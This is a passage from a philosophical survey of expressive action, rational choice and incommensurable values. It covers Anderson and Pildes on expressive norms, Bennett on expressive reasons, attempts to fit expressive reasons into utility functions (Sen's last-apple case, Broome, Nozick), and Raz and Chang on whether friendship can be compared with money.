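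The distinction between expression and communication is a good answer to Adler's claim that such actions are meaningless. But Anderson had encouraged this confusion by sometimes writing as if valuing something meant communicating its importance. The philosopher John Broome had also taken her to be talking about communication, and Anderson and Pildes say he made the same mistake.

Their reply also makes the theory less ambitious. If expressive norms govern only how people take other values into account, the norms must get their content from those values. Anderson and Pildes accept this, and say that in constitutional law the content comes from principles such as equal citizenship and religious toleration. A critic may ask whether these principles would be enough without any appeal to expression. Anderson and Pildes answer that people realize such values largely by acting on some reasons and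 refusing to act on others. For instance, a state does not treat its citizens as equals if it gives them equal benefits out of contempt for some of them.

The distinction resolves only part of the disagreement, because people do sometimes communicate attitudes. Adler thinks an insulting law matters because of its effects, such as causing psychological trauma or persuading others to look down on its targets. A consequentialist can object to those effects without an expressive theory. Anderson and Pildes reply that communication is something a speaker and a listener do together. On their view, when both acknowledge the speaker's attitude, they share an understanding of the terms of their relationship, and a relationship of contempt is harmful in itself. Anderson and Pildes add that Adler would let a court strike down a law for making people feel inferior but not for manifesting the state's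 low regard for them. Many people will agree that this is backwards, but anyone who thinks relationships can harm people only through their effects has little reason to be persuaded.

### Actions without a further goal

The means-end test applies to someone who does one thing for the sake of another. But people often act out of emotion without any further goal, as when a man kicks his broken-down car or ruffles his daughter's hair. He might ruffle her hair to show her that he loves her, but normally he just does it out of affection. Bennett (2021) asks in *The Problem of Expressive Action* how such actions can be rational when neither self-interest nor duty nor good consequences recommend them.

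There are several grounds for thinking they cannot be. It seems wrong to explain the hair-ruffling by a purpose, since the man did it out of affection. If the affection is enough to explain it, reasons also seem redundant. And the only explanation of why an angry man kicks his car may be that angry people do such things. The philosophers Adam Kovach and Craig De Lancey explain many emotional actions in a similar way. On their account, certain situations automatically trigger a program of bodily changes and stereotyped behavior that bypasses reasoning and that humans share with other animals.

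Bennett thinks that this account is too simple, and gives the example of Achilles. After Hector kills his beloved Patroclus, Achilles kills Hector and drags Hector's body around the walls of Troy. Grief alone does not explain this. Achilles also sees Patroclus's death as a defeat that he can never undo, and he refuses to accept it. By desecrating the body and keeping it from Hector's family, he tries to reduce the man who defeated him to nothing. Patroclus's mother would probably not do the same, because she would not take the death as a blow to her pride. We can therefore say how Achilles sees his situation and what he thinks counts in favor of his action, even though his reasons are bad.

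Another explanation, from Jean-Paul Sartre and Peter Goldie, is that people sometimes act out a wish that they cannot or may not fulfill. This may be true of a jealous person who gouges the eyes out of a rival's picture. But if it were true of all emotional action, anyone who understood what she was doing would have to regard it as irrational. Bennett points out that people can hug a friend in sympathy, fully understand what they are doing, and still think it the right thing to do.

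Bennett himself holds that there are distinctively *expressive reasons*. A person sometimes has reason to do justice to a situation whether or not she can change it, and she does so by acting in a way that symbolizes what is important about it. For example, a believer who kneels in church lowers himself before a god whom he regards as immeasurably higher. Bennett distinguishes such actions from those that an emotion merely causes, such as running away from a human shape in the corner of a dark room.

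In the later article, Bennett argues that the usual kinds of reason do not explain such actions. If a woman needs her son to join her in mourning his grandfather, her need gives him a reason to do it, but he also has reason to mourn for his grandfather's sake. A person who apologizes for a serious wrong mainly to benefit himself undermines the apology. John Skorupski derives reasons like these from emotions. On his principle, whatever gives someone reason to feel an emotion also gives her reason to do what the emotion prompts, so anyone with reason to feel grateful has reason to give thanks. Bennett objects that Skorupski does not explain why the principle is true, and that it may have exceptions. When a tiger approaches, people have reason to be afraid and reason to run, but their reason to run is probably that they want to stay alive.

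Bennett proposes instead that people have reason to *mark* extraordinary situations, such as a death, an arrival or an act of generosity, so that these stand out from ordinary events. Some ways of marking a situation are better than others, because the action has to capture something about the situation. Nobody can normally thank a neighbor by leaving a mound of dung at her door, and Bennett thinks this is not only because she would misunderstand it. An embrace expresses the wish to keep someone close, and an apologizer's deferential posture reflects that his wrongdoing has put his place in the relationship in doubt. What a gesture symbolizes may vary between cultures, but Bennett thinks the reason to mark a situation may be the same across them. That reason also does not depend on an audience, since people can give thanks or apologize in private.

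Bennett thinks that Anderson's theory is incomplete because it does not explain what is special about expressive norms. Anderson says that they are backward-looking, govern intentions and are not instrumental, but many other norms share these features. This makes it hard for Anderson to answer the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who think that any supposed expressive wrong is either a familiar wrong, such as exploitation, or not convincingly a wrong at all. Bennett replies that, like Adler, they assume that expression matters only as communication.

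Bennett's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on the other explanations being worse. He does not rule out a two-level theory, on which people should give thanks and mourn without thinking about the results, although good results ultimately justify these practices. He also concedes that someone who ruffles a child's hair may simply be following a social script. The expressive reason may then explain why the script makes sense without guiding her action. Bennett's examples are more persuasive against the consequentialist claim that the right response to any value is to promote it, because a man who mourns his grandfather need not expect anyone, himself included, to be better off.

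## Whether a utility function can take in expressive reasons

A defender of the maximizing model can accept every example of expressive action and count the expression as part of the outcome. A man who mourns his grandfather then brings about a state of affairs in which he has mourned, which he ranks above one in which he has not. This is the strongest reply to Anderson, because the defender need not disagree with her about what anyone should do.

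The man who could keep his friend happy by lying about her husband's affair might give her happiness a value of 7 and her distress a value of 2. If nothing else mattered to him, he would lie. But if we add 10 to any outcome in which he has treated her with respect, telling the truth scores 12 and lying still scores 7. A defender of utility functions can even imitate norms that exclude a reason, because utilities belong to whole outcomes. Her happiness can count for 7 when it doesn't depend on a lie and for nothing when it does.

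### The last apple

A case from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen shows how the reply works. A dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it but takes nothing, because taking the last one is rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, she chooses x from the menu {x, y} but would choose y from the menu {x, y, z}.

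These choices violate contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The requirement normally seems sensible. Someone who orders soup when the restaurant also has salad and fish should not switch to salad just because the fish has run out. No utility function over x, y and z fits the guest's choices, because choosing y from the larger menu requires u(y) to be at least as high as u(x), and refusing y in the smaller one requires u(x) to be higher than u(y).

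The defender replies that y is really two options, because taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two apples is not. If taking one of two apples has a utility of 2, taking nothing 1 and taking the last apple 0, the guest maximizes utility in both situations. She also satisfies contraction consistency, because the option she chose from the larger menu is not on the smaller one.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued more generally that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices look inconsistent if we know only which fruit she took, but orderly once we know about her manners.

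Sen also used a case in which the menu matters for a different reason. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. As Bossert and Suzumura (2008) explain in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, he learns something about the house from the longer menu. Suppose he gives tea in a house without drugs a utility of 10, staying at home 5, and tea in a house with drugs 0. Before he hears about the cocaine, he will go if he thinks the chance that the house is free of drugs is more than a half. Once he hears about it, he knows the house has drugs, so he stays at home. Ordinary expected utility reasoning explains this without expressive reasons. The guest with the apples, by contrast, learns nothing from the second apple, but its presence changes what she would be doing by taking the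 first.

### Why redescription needs a limit

The method that makes the guest's choices fit utility maximization would do the same for anyone's. If each option is described as "choosing this from that menu", no option ever appears on two menus. We can then assign a utility of 1 to every option the person chooses and 0 to every option she rejects, so she maximizes utility whatever she does. Even a guest who takes an apple only when the number of apples in the basket is prime would count as maximizing utility. If the model allows this, it no longer forbids anything, so meeting its standard is trivial.

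John Broome discusses the problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). One of his examples is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay when he could go mountaineering, so his preferences are circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering are different outcomes, and that his preferences are not circular once the two are distinguished.

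Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may then count his two ways of staying at home as different outcomes if it is rational to care about cowardice. Sen's guest may distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, because courtesy is a reason to prefer the second. The guest who counts primes cannot draw a similar distinction unless someone can explain why a prime number of apples should matter.

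This limit lets the axioms rule out some preferences again, but it also makes formal rationality depend on substantive rationality. We can't tell whether Maurice's preferences are transitive until we know which differences are worth caring about. Broome uses this against a moderate follower of Hume, who holds that any preferences are rationally acceptable as long as they are coherent. If she puts no limit on redescription, any preferences count as coherent, but if she adopts Broome's limit, she accepts that reason sometimes requires people to be indifferent.

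Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the moderate position. He argues that standard decision theory starts by assuming that a description of the decision contains everything relevant to the agent, and does not determine whether that description is legitimate. This suggests a weaker limit than Broome's, set by what the person actually cares about. If Maurice does not mind being a coward and only mentions cowardice when someone points out that his preferences are circular, he can't use it to defend them. The weaker limit is enough to stop the model from being empty, but economists who identify preferences with choices can't apply it, since Maurice's choices look the same whether he cares about cowardice or not.

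Neither limit fully vindicates Anderson. A moderate Humean can accept Mamou's argument and say that the model was never meant to tell people what to care about. But Broome's question, whether a difference between two outcomes gives anyone a reason to prefer one of them, is very close to Anderson's question about which valuations make sense. Anyone who answers Anderson by redescribing outcomes and then adopts Broome's limit needs the kind of theory she was trying to provide.

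Expressive outcomes also fit badly into von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery whose prizes are outcomes. A guest's "leaving the last apple out of courtesy" would have to be a possible prize. But if a coin toss decides who gets the apple, the guest has not left it out of courtesy, so the toss cannot produce that outcome. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids this difficulty because his agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what she does, and need not consider every lottery. However, her preferences determine her utilities less precisely than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

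### Treating the norm as a constraint

Bossert and Suzumura leave the apples as they are and change the definition of rational choice. In their theory, a norm is a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that people may not choose from it. For Sen's guest, the only pair is the menu {x, y} and the option y. An option is admissible on a menu if the norm does not forbid choosing it there. Given the norm, the guest's choices are rational if there is a single preference relation such that, from every menu, she chooses exactly the admissible options that are at least as good as every other admissible option.

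In Bossert and Suzumura's theory, when the basket holds one apple, taking nothing is the guest's only admissible option, so she takes nothing. When it holds two, every option is admissible, and she takes the apple she likes. She prefers an apple to nothing both times. This seems truer to the case than redescription does, because the guest still wants the last apple when she declines it, and that is why declining it is polite. The theory resembles Anderson and Pildes's account of norms that exclude reasons, but Bossert and Suzumura's norms exclude options, whatever the reason for choosing them.

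Once we fix the norm, the theory rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose the guest takes nothing from a basket of two apples but takes the first apple from a basket of three. The norm against taking the last apple forbids nothing on either menu. Her choice from three apples shows that she finds the first apple at least as good as everything else there, including everything on the smaller menu. She should therefore have been willing to take it from the basket of two, so no preference relation can explain both choices.

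But if any norm is allowed, the theory rules out no pattern of choices. We can always write down a norm that forbids, on each menu, every option the person did not choose. Only the options she chose are then admissible, so a preference relation that ranks everything equally rationalizes her choices. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on norms, although they say they do not regard every norm as desirable. So even if we treat the guest's manners as a constraint instead of as part of the outcome, we still have to say which manners, or which norms, count.

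### Symbolic utility

Robert Nozick took a position halfway between Anderson and the maximizers in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He thought that actions can stand for something, and that people rationally care about what their actions stand for as well as what they cause. According to Anderson and Pildes, he held that this symbolic connection lets an action express an attitude, belief, value or emotion. He also admitted that his earlier libertarian political theory had looked only at what government is for and neglected what it means, particularly the importance of people jointly and publicly expressing their ties to one another.

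Nozick gives each action a score, which he calls its decision value:

decision value = (a × causal expected utility) + (b × evidential expected utility) + (c × symbolic utility).

Causal expected utility concerns what an action is likely to bring about, evidential expected utility concerns what it is a sign of, and symbolic utility concerns what it stands for. The weights a, b and c reflect how much the agent trusts each consideration. In the apple case, taking the last apple stands for greed and taking one of two does not, so taking the same apple can have different decision values on different menus.

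Nozick attaches symbolic utility to the action itself, so he does not have to treat politeness as one of its results. Nor does he assume that symbolic utility obeys the expected utility formula. He suggested that certainty may have a symbolic value of its own, which could explain the preferences in Allais's puzzle. He departs from the maximizing model in these respects, but his agent still adds everything up and chooses the action with the highest total. If c is above zero but not enormous, a large enough benefit will always make up for an insult. Anderson can agree that people should sometimes put up with an insult for something important, but she would object to treating every benefit as something to weigh against it, since a loving son does not see his own comfort as a small reason to neglect his mother.

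Symbolic utility also needs a standard for when it is appropriate to act on a symbol. A man who compulsively washes his hands to get rid of his guilt acts for the sake of what washing stands for. Unless we can say why his symbolism is worse than that of an apology, adding symbolic utility lets us describe him but not judge whether he is rational.

### Commitment and shared identity

Sen's alternative to redescription is to deny that rational people always pursue their own goals. In the 1970s he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, and you act to stop it partly for that reason, you act from sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment.

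Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but complains that they still equate rationality with pursuing it. A defender of utility maximization can agree, since people in the model can want anything. Sen goes further, saying that people can also follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. In an example he gives elsewhere, a passenger is enjoying the sun in a window seat when her neighbor asks her to lower the shade so he can see his computer screen and play a silly game. She doesn't think the game is worth playing and has no wish to promote it, but she lowers the shade.

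This claim puzzles many philosophers because, on the usual account, an action is something a person does to achieve her goals in light of her beliefs. If lowering the shade serves none of the passenger's goals, it is hard to see how it counts as her action. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* presents this as a dilemma. Either something outside the passenger's own motives moves her, in which case her action does not express her agency, or her own motives move her, in which case commitment has not displaced her goals. Cudd, who is sympathetic to Sen, tries to resolve the dilemma by broadening the theory of agency.

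Philip Pettit offers an interpretation that needs no such change. He argues in *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005) that Sen has too narrow a view of what beliefs and desires allow. Sen appears to think that people who act on their beliefs and desires can deliberate only from standing goals that form an integrated system. But people also form new goals on particular occasions, some of which give priority to another person's good. On this reading, the passenger acquires the goal of letting her neighbor see his screen when he asks, so she lowers the shade. Pettit's interpretation is attractive because it keeps what is plausible in Sen's example. It also makes the passenger harder to predict with a fixed utility function, since her goals change when someone speaks to her.

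In her 2001 article on preference, Anderson defended Sen by arguing that committed people often act as members of a group. Suppose two neighbors share a snowed-in driveway, and one of them, Ann, values the possible results as follows.

| | The neighbor shovels | The neighbor stays indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shovels | 3 | 0 |
| Ann stays indoors | 4 | 1 |

The neighbor's values are the same as Ann's with the roles reversed. Each does better by staying indoors, whatever the other does, so if both maximize they each end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Anderson argues that which principle of choice is rational depends on whom a person identifies with. If Ann thinks of herself and her neighbor as "us", she asks what they should do together. The best combination is for both to shovel, so she shovels.

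A maximizer can try to get the same result by giving Ann 2 extra points for doing her share. Shoveling then beats staying indoors by 5 to 4 if the neighbor shovels, and by 2 to 1 if he doesn't. But this makes Ann shovel all winter even if he never does, which is more like self-sacrifice than cooperation. Suppose instead that she gets the extra points only when both shovel. Shoveling is now worth 5 if the neighbor shovels and 0 if he doesn't, so she should shovel only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to. He is in the same position, so each has to predict what the other will do, and neither can work that out from the utilities. People who ask what "we" should do can avoid this problem because they compare the combinations of actions directly.

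The advantage is smaller than it looks, since Ann also needs reason to believe that her neighbor thinks of them as "us". If he doesn't, she has no group to act as a member of. Still, two neighbors who know that they share a frame know what to do, which they wouldn't if they knew only each other's conditional preferences. Schmid (2009) defends Sen along similar lines. He thinks that even sympathetic readers tend to reject Sen's claim that committed people do more than pursue their own goals, but that it makes good sense when the goal is collective.

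Anderson's article also explains a problem with putting manners and loyalties into the utility function. Economists use the same preferences to measure welfare. The dinner guest would be better off with the apple, so a ranking that places taking it below taking nothing does not measure her welfare. If the defender leaves her manners out, the ranking might measure her welfare but will not explain what she does. So an economist who uses the total that people would pay for a public project to measure how much better off it would make them cannot include everything that moves them to pay.

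The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends economists' use of preferences against Sen, accepts this consequence. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, which includes everything the person thinks relevant to the choice. On this definition, the guest prefers to leave the last apple, so we need not say that she chooses against her preference. He concludes that preferences are at best evidence about welfare, and good evidence only when people are well informed and looking after their own interests. This is a coherent way to keep the maximizing model. But the guest arrives at a total evaluation only after considering how much she wants the apple and what courtesy requires, so her preference is her conclusion and does not explain how she reached it.

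### Representing choices and giving reasons

Moral philosophers have worked for several decades on a similar maneuver called consequentializing. They take a theory that is not about consequences and build a ranking of outcomes on which the right action is always the one with the best outcome. Suppose a theory forbids a woman to lie even to stop two other people from lying. If everyone shared one ranking on which lies were bad, one lie would be better than two, and she ought to lie. So the consequentializer gives each person her own ranking, on which her own lie is worse than two lies by others. If the theory also forbids her to lie today to avoid lying twice tomorrow, her ranking has to change from one day to the next.

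Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that consequentializers can match the verdicts of a wide range of theories in this way. But Campbell Brown argues that the method fails for some theories if consequentialism keeps enough content to be worth holding, for instance by requiring that everyone share one ranking and that every situation contain at least one permissible action. So a consequentializer faces much the same choice as the defender of the guest. He can match more theories by dropping restrictions, but matching them then means less.

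Matching the verdicts also leaves open why they are correct. If the consequentializer ranks a person's lies low only because the original theory forbids them, the ranking cannot explain what is wrong with lying. Portmore answers that the ranking reflects how much reason each person has to prefer the outcomes, and that these reasons do not depend on the verdicts. Anderson would reply that a person's main reason to prefer an outcome in which she has not deceived her friend is that she owes her friend respect. This is a substantive dispute about value, and the existence of a suitable ranking does not support either side.

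A formalist about utility can include expressive reasons without difficulty, but the utilities she assigns are not the agent's reasons for anything, because she derives them from preferences the agent already has. A psychological realist uses utility to describe what moves people, so if he puts "having expressed respect" into the function, he implies that respectful people want to have expressed respect. But someone who wanted this might insult a colleague today so that she could offer two generous apologies next week. The realist can block this by giving today's insult more weight than next week's apologies, but he knows to do so only because he already knows how a respectful person behaves.

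Yet preferences can reveal more about reasons than this suggests. Suppose that two men refuse to lie to their friends, one out of respect and the other because he hates feeling guilty. Their utilities may match across every choice they have faced. But if someone offers them a pill that removes guilt, the second man will take it and lie, while the first will refuse it. With enough hypothetical choices like this, a defender of utility theory can distinguish most of the motives that matter to Anderson. The first man's preferences would then include refusing the pill, but they don't show whether his friend deserves his respect.

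## Raz and Anderson on goods that cannot be weighed against money

Every attempt to fit the guest's manners or a friend's loyalty into a utility function assumed that the agent could rank them against other goods. Raz and Anderson both argue that some goods can't be ranked this way. In their view, someone who values a friendship properly can't regard it as better than, worse than or equal to a sum of money. They call such goods "incommensurable".

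Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, criticizes both arguments. She imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. The offer raises the questions of whether a friend would have to refuse and whether the friendship and the money are comparable. It seems natural to begin with comparability, because if the friendship is in fact worth more than the money, it would be odd if being Eve's friend required Chang to act as if it were not. Raz and Anderson begin instead with how a friend must respond, and infer from this that the goods are incomparable. Chang calls this *constitutive* incomparability, because on their view being incomparable with money is part of what friendship is.

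Raz and Anderson use "money" to mean what Chang calls mere market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise. The restriction matters because if a million dollars would pay for an operation to save one's mother's life, the choice would really be between a friend and a mother. Their arguments may apply to much more than friendship. If human life is also incomparable with market goods, it is unclear how a government should decide what to spend on rescuing sailors from a sunken submarine, or how Ford should have judged a design for its Pinto car that saved $100 million but made deaths more likely.

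### Raz on refusing the billionaire

In the chapter on incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz begins his argument by observing that most people would refuse money to give up a friend, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man is offered a significant sum to leave his spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusal and indignation are part of these relationships, and that anyone who lacks them has a different kind of relationship. Social conventions determine which responses belong to friendship. If Eve is depressed, for instance, a friend may listen to her troubles or try to help, but can't take advantage of her low mood to get a favor.

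Raz holds that some acts symbolize a view about value. Burning the American flag symbolizes deep dissatisfaction with the country, and refusing to sell a friendship symbolizes a high regard for friendship. This helps to explain why many people who would never sell a friendship are willing to move far away for a better-paid job. Similarly, most people would not take a lump sum to expose themselves to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one. These differences would be hard to explain if all that mattered were how much friendship or health people lost and how much money they gained.

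Raz argues that companionship "is not up for sale" but is one part of a life that also includes work. It competes legitimately with the other parts, and people may strike their own balance between them. He adds that some balances show a lack of loyalty, so moving away for a job is not always innocent. But it need not show disrespect for the relationship, as taking money not to see someone does.

Refusing money for a friendship can symbolize high regard only if the person has some belief about how the two compare. As Chang reconstructs the argument, Raz identifies this belief by elimination. The friend can't believe that the money is better or that the two are equally good, since neither belief would support regarding friendship more highly than money. Nor can she believe that the friendship is better, because she should then be willing to give up money to get a friend, and people are as unwilling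 to buy friends as to sell them. That leaves the belief that the two are incomparable. Raz concludes that only people who believe this are capable of having friends.

Raz says that friends' belief that friendship and money are incomparable is true for people who take part in friendship. Someone who says that money matters more to him than friends makes no mistake and does no wrong, so long as he knows that this view disqualifies him from friendship. People like him "are simply incapable of having friends". Raz compares them to people who neglect their musical abilities to pursue other goals, and whose lives are poorer in some ways and richer in others. Friendship and money may therefore be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, and there is no neutral standpoint from which either of them is wrong.

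This concession also explains why Raz denies that friendship outranks money. He thinks that if it did, anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason. Reiff, in *Incommensurability and moral value*, goes further and argues that incommensurability is a presupposition rather than a theory about value, and that people are free to adopt or reject it depending on which conception of morality they embrace. People have less freedom on Raz's view, because they can't stop believing that friendship and money are incommensurable and still have friends.

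### What a friend has to believe

Chang grants, for the sake of argument, that a friend must refuse the billionaire, but she denies that a friend must also think friendship and money incomparable. Suppose the offer is one dollar. It is hard to see how someone could stop being Eve's friend by judging the friendship to be worth more than that. We might expect any real friend to make this judgement.

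She also imagines a person who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable until someone asks her. It would be strange if her answer determined whether she had ever had any friends. If she said she would sell a friendship for a dollar, we might well conclude that she doesn't know what friendship is. But she might reach her view about comparability through philosophical reflection, and changing her mind about a philosophical question wouldn't end her friendships.

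Raz could reply that people's behavior shows that they hold the belief, whatever they say. But a person who refuses to give up a friendship for a dollar would do the same if she thought the friendship better, so her refusal doesn't show that she holds the belief.

Another objection is that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is equally incomparable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a higher regard for friendship. Someone may have no high regard for limericks or elevator music and still think that they can't be compared. Chang suspects that the argument is appealing because people also use "incomparable" more loosely. When they call Maurizio Pollini's performance of Chopin's Preludes incomparable, they mean that it is far better than others. Believing that friendship is incomparable in this sense does express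 high regard, but it also implies that friendship and money are comparable.

One might defend Raz by pointing out that most things people deal with have a price, so exempting something from pricing can honor it, even if the exemption implies nothing about whether it is better than money. But someone can also honor friendship by believing that it is not a commodity, or that no sum of money could replace it. As Chang notes, a person could hold either belief and still think that friendship is better than any amount of money.

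Raz saw a further gap in the argument by elimination. A person might want above all to avoid exchanging friendship for money directly, and otherwise prefer friendship to money. This is the method of redescribing outcomes that worked for the dinner guest. Suppose a woman gives friendship a utility of 5 and money 1, and subtracts 10 for any direct exchange between them. If she has the friend, she gets 5 by refusing to sell and 1 − 10 = −9 by selling. If she has the money, she gets 1 by keeping it and 5 − 10 = −5 by buying a friend. She refuses both trades, although she ranks friendship above money. Her ranking also passes Broome's test for redescription, because Raz has explained why it makes sense to care about the difference between selling a friend and moving away.

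Raz accepts that a ranking like this fits what people do, but he denies that it represents how they value things. If people thought friendship better than money, he says, they would have to regard those who forgo it for money as acting wrongly and against reason, and on reflection most people don't.

Chang answers that people who pursue money at the expense of friendship sometimes do make a mistake. Suppose someone has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and has an equal chance of getting either. He should pursue friends, and anyone who appreciates both goods would. If he already had as many close relationships as he could manage but no luxuries, he might be right to pursue luxuries. So whether choosing money is a mistake depends on what else a person has.

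She also uses Raz's own relativism against him. He allows that friendship and money can be incomparable from the standpoint of friends without implying that outsiders who disagree are mistaken. But then friendship could be better than money from that standpoint, again without implying that outsiders are mistaken. This seems to remove his reason for denying that friendship is better. He could insist that judgments of "better" always hold for everyone, but he would then have to explain why judgments of "incomparable" do not.

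Finally, Chang doubts that people are unwilling to buy friends. She thinks they don't because they can't. Money can help create the conditions for a friendship, but the care that friendship requires takes time to develop. Suppose that God offered a lonely rich man a shared history with a friend in exchange for his yacht. Chang thinks he should accept. The case is less decisive than she suggests, because the man gets a past in which he and his friend came to care about each other in the ordinary way, and he might be ashamed to tell his friend about the yacht. She is more convincing about other goods that people would never sell. Anyone who could save a life by giving up a toaster oven should do so.

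Raz's distinction between selling a friendship and moving away survives these objections. The legal theorist Richard Warner interprets Raz's argument in terms of exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to leave certain considerations out of a decision. Chang is sympathetic to this focus, but she notes that Raz doesn't explicitly make this connection. On Warner's interpretation, a friend does not let the billionaire's offer count in favor of ending the friendship, although she may let a better job count in favor of moving. This resembles Anderson and Pildes's account of norms that exclude reasons, and it doesn't require incomparability, just as a judge can ignore a bribe without believing that justice and money are incomparable.

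### Anderson on comparisons that have no use

In a 1997 essay, Anderson argues that friendship and money are incomparable from the standpoint of reason itself, not only for people who have friends. On her theory, a thing is good if it makes sense to value it, so value judgements exist to guide people's attitudes and actions. She concludes that a value judgement with no practical function has no truth value. If there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, it is not true that either is better or that they are equal, and the goods are incomparable. She calls this the "no good reasons" principle. The incomparability of friendship and money is constitutive because the attitudes a friend merits help to make friendship the good it is and also leave no good reason to compare it with money.

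Chang grants the principle for the sake of argument, but many people would not. In her *Introduction* to an earlier collection on the subject, she complains that some arguments for incomparability depend on controversial general positions such as verificationism, the view that a statement nobody could verify has no meaning. Anderson's principle is about whether a comparison is useful rather than whether anyone can verify it, but it is open to a similar complaint. Someone who thinks that one act can be kinder than another even if nobody ever needs to know will reject the principle.

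Anderson describes three ways in which there can be no good reason to compare two goods. One is that the comparison is pointless. She thinks that only "philistines, snobs, and prigs" would want to compile a guide to the ten billion greatest artworks. Chang replies that such comparisons can be useful in other settings. A charity might have to choose between funding a performance of a Bach concerto and an exhibition of a Picasso nude, and the artistic merit of the two works would surely be relevant, along with other considerations. The judge of a youth art contest might have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. Chang thinks that for any two things there is some possible choice in which comparing them would have a point. If so, Anderson's principle never yields incomparability.

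Chang's reply is convincing about single comparisons, but a ranking of ten billion works settles about fifty billion billion pairs, and compiling it could be foolish even if each pair were worth comparing on some occasion. Anderson might answer that the charity compares the works only for its own purposes, whereas she means their overall value. But Chang holds that every comparison is made in some respect. If "overall value" does not name a respect in which the works can differ, then they are *noncomparable* in that respect, as the number four and the color blue are noncomparable with respect to tastiness. This threatens rational choice only if someone has to choose between the works on that basis.

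In Anderson's second case, it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods, as when a person decides how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Chang points out that a person may choose between chocolate cake and passion fruit mousse on a whim and still have good reason to compare their nutritional content. If reason required her to choose on a whim, she would no longer be free to. In any case, these choices don't need reasons, and incomparability matters mainly for choices that do, such as whether to give up a friend for money, which Anderson would hardly leave to whim.

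In Anderson's third case, the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. She says that in ordinary moral thought you ask what you owe your mother and your friend in the circumstances, not whether the life or the friendship is worth more on a common scale. If their values were scalar, you would have reason to have as many mothers and friends as possible, or to have the same attitude toward both to different degrees. But love for a mother differs in kind from love for a friend. Anderson concludes that such goods have a status rather than a weight, and that you should give each its due. Since goods with a status and goods with a weight play different roles in deliberation, she thinks trying to compare them is incoherent.

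Chang thinks that this argument makes too many assumptions about what comparing involves.

- Comparison does not require a common unit, as the case of justice and mercy illustrates. One friendship is better than another if it is at least as good in every aspect and better in one.
- The things need not differ only in how much of some value they have. A Monet is better than a finger painting because its beauty is of a different quality.
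- Comparing options doesn't commit anyone to maximizing, because a person may compare them and then choose one that is merely good enough.
- One act can be better than another as a way of fulfilling one's duty, whichever has the better consequences.

Without these assumptions, the difference between status and weight does not make comparison incoherent. A friendship, for example, is clearly better than a stick of bubble gum, even though the friendship has a status and the gum has at most a weight.

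However, Chang's reply does not refute everything Anderson says about the dying mother. Suppose a son concludes that he owes it to his mother to save her life, even if he loses his friend. Chang can say that saving her is the better act with respect to what he owes people. This is true, but the son reached his conclusion by thinking about his obligations, and the comparison may only restate that conclusion. Chang thinks that choices need comparisons to justify them, while Anderson thinks that norms of rationality can justify a choice even between incomparable goods. The son's case is compatible with both views, so deciding between them requires a general theory of justified choice.

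### Higher goods and emphatic comparability

Anderson also says that people sometimes refuse to call one good "more" valuable than another because they think it belongs on a higher level. In these cases, she writes, we "reject commensuration in favor of hierarchy". Chang replies that a higher good is a better one. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she had already argued that much of the intuitive appeal of incomparability comes from too narrow an idea of comparison. Her alternative is a kind of comparability she calls emphatic.

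The usual account of higher goods is lexical superiority, on which even the slightest amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. Chang thinks that this goes too far. She describes a friendship with her local butcher. They ask about each other's children and talk about the weather, but the pleasantries are a little forced, and she leaves with her beef. The friendship is worth having, but it does not seem better in itself than a million dollars' worth of market goods. Nor does the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public seem better than a billion dollars' worth, although freedom is a higher good than money. Chang therefore compares particular goods instead of types:

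A is emphatically better than B when A is better than both B and anything of B's type that is at least as good as B.

Chang's friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than the million and would still be better however many dollars the billionaire added. The comparison is strictly between having the friendship with the money Chang already has and having an extra million without the friendship. One type of good is higher than another if some particular good of the first type is emphatically better than some particular good of the second. So friendship can be a higher type of good than money even though a million dollars is better than Chang's friendship with the butcher. The million is not emphatically better than that friendship, because the friendship would be better than the million if Chang and the butcher became as close as she and Eve are.

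This account faces a difficulty. Friendships can be arranged in a series from the butcher's to Eve's, each slightly closer than the last. A large enough sum outweighs the butcher's friendship, but no sum outweighs Eve's. If closer friendships are always better, there must be a point in the series where a slight improvement turns a friendship that some sum outweighs into one that no sum does. Chang accepts that there is a threshold, and a defender could say that its location is vague. Lexical superiority avoids the problem only by ranking even the butcher's friendship above any sum of money.

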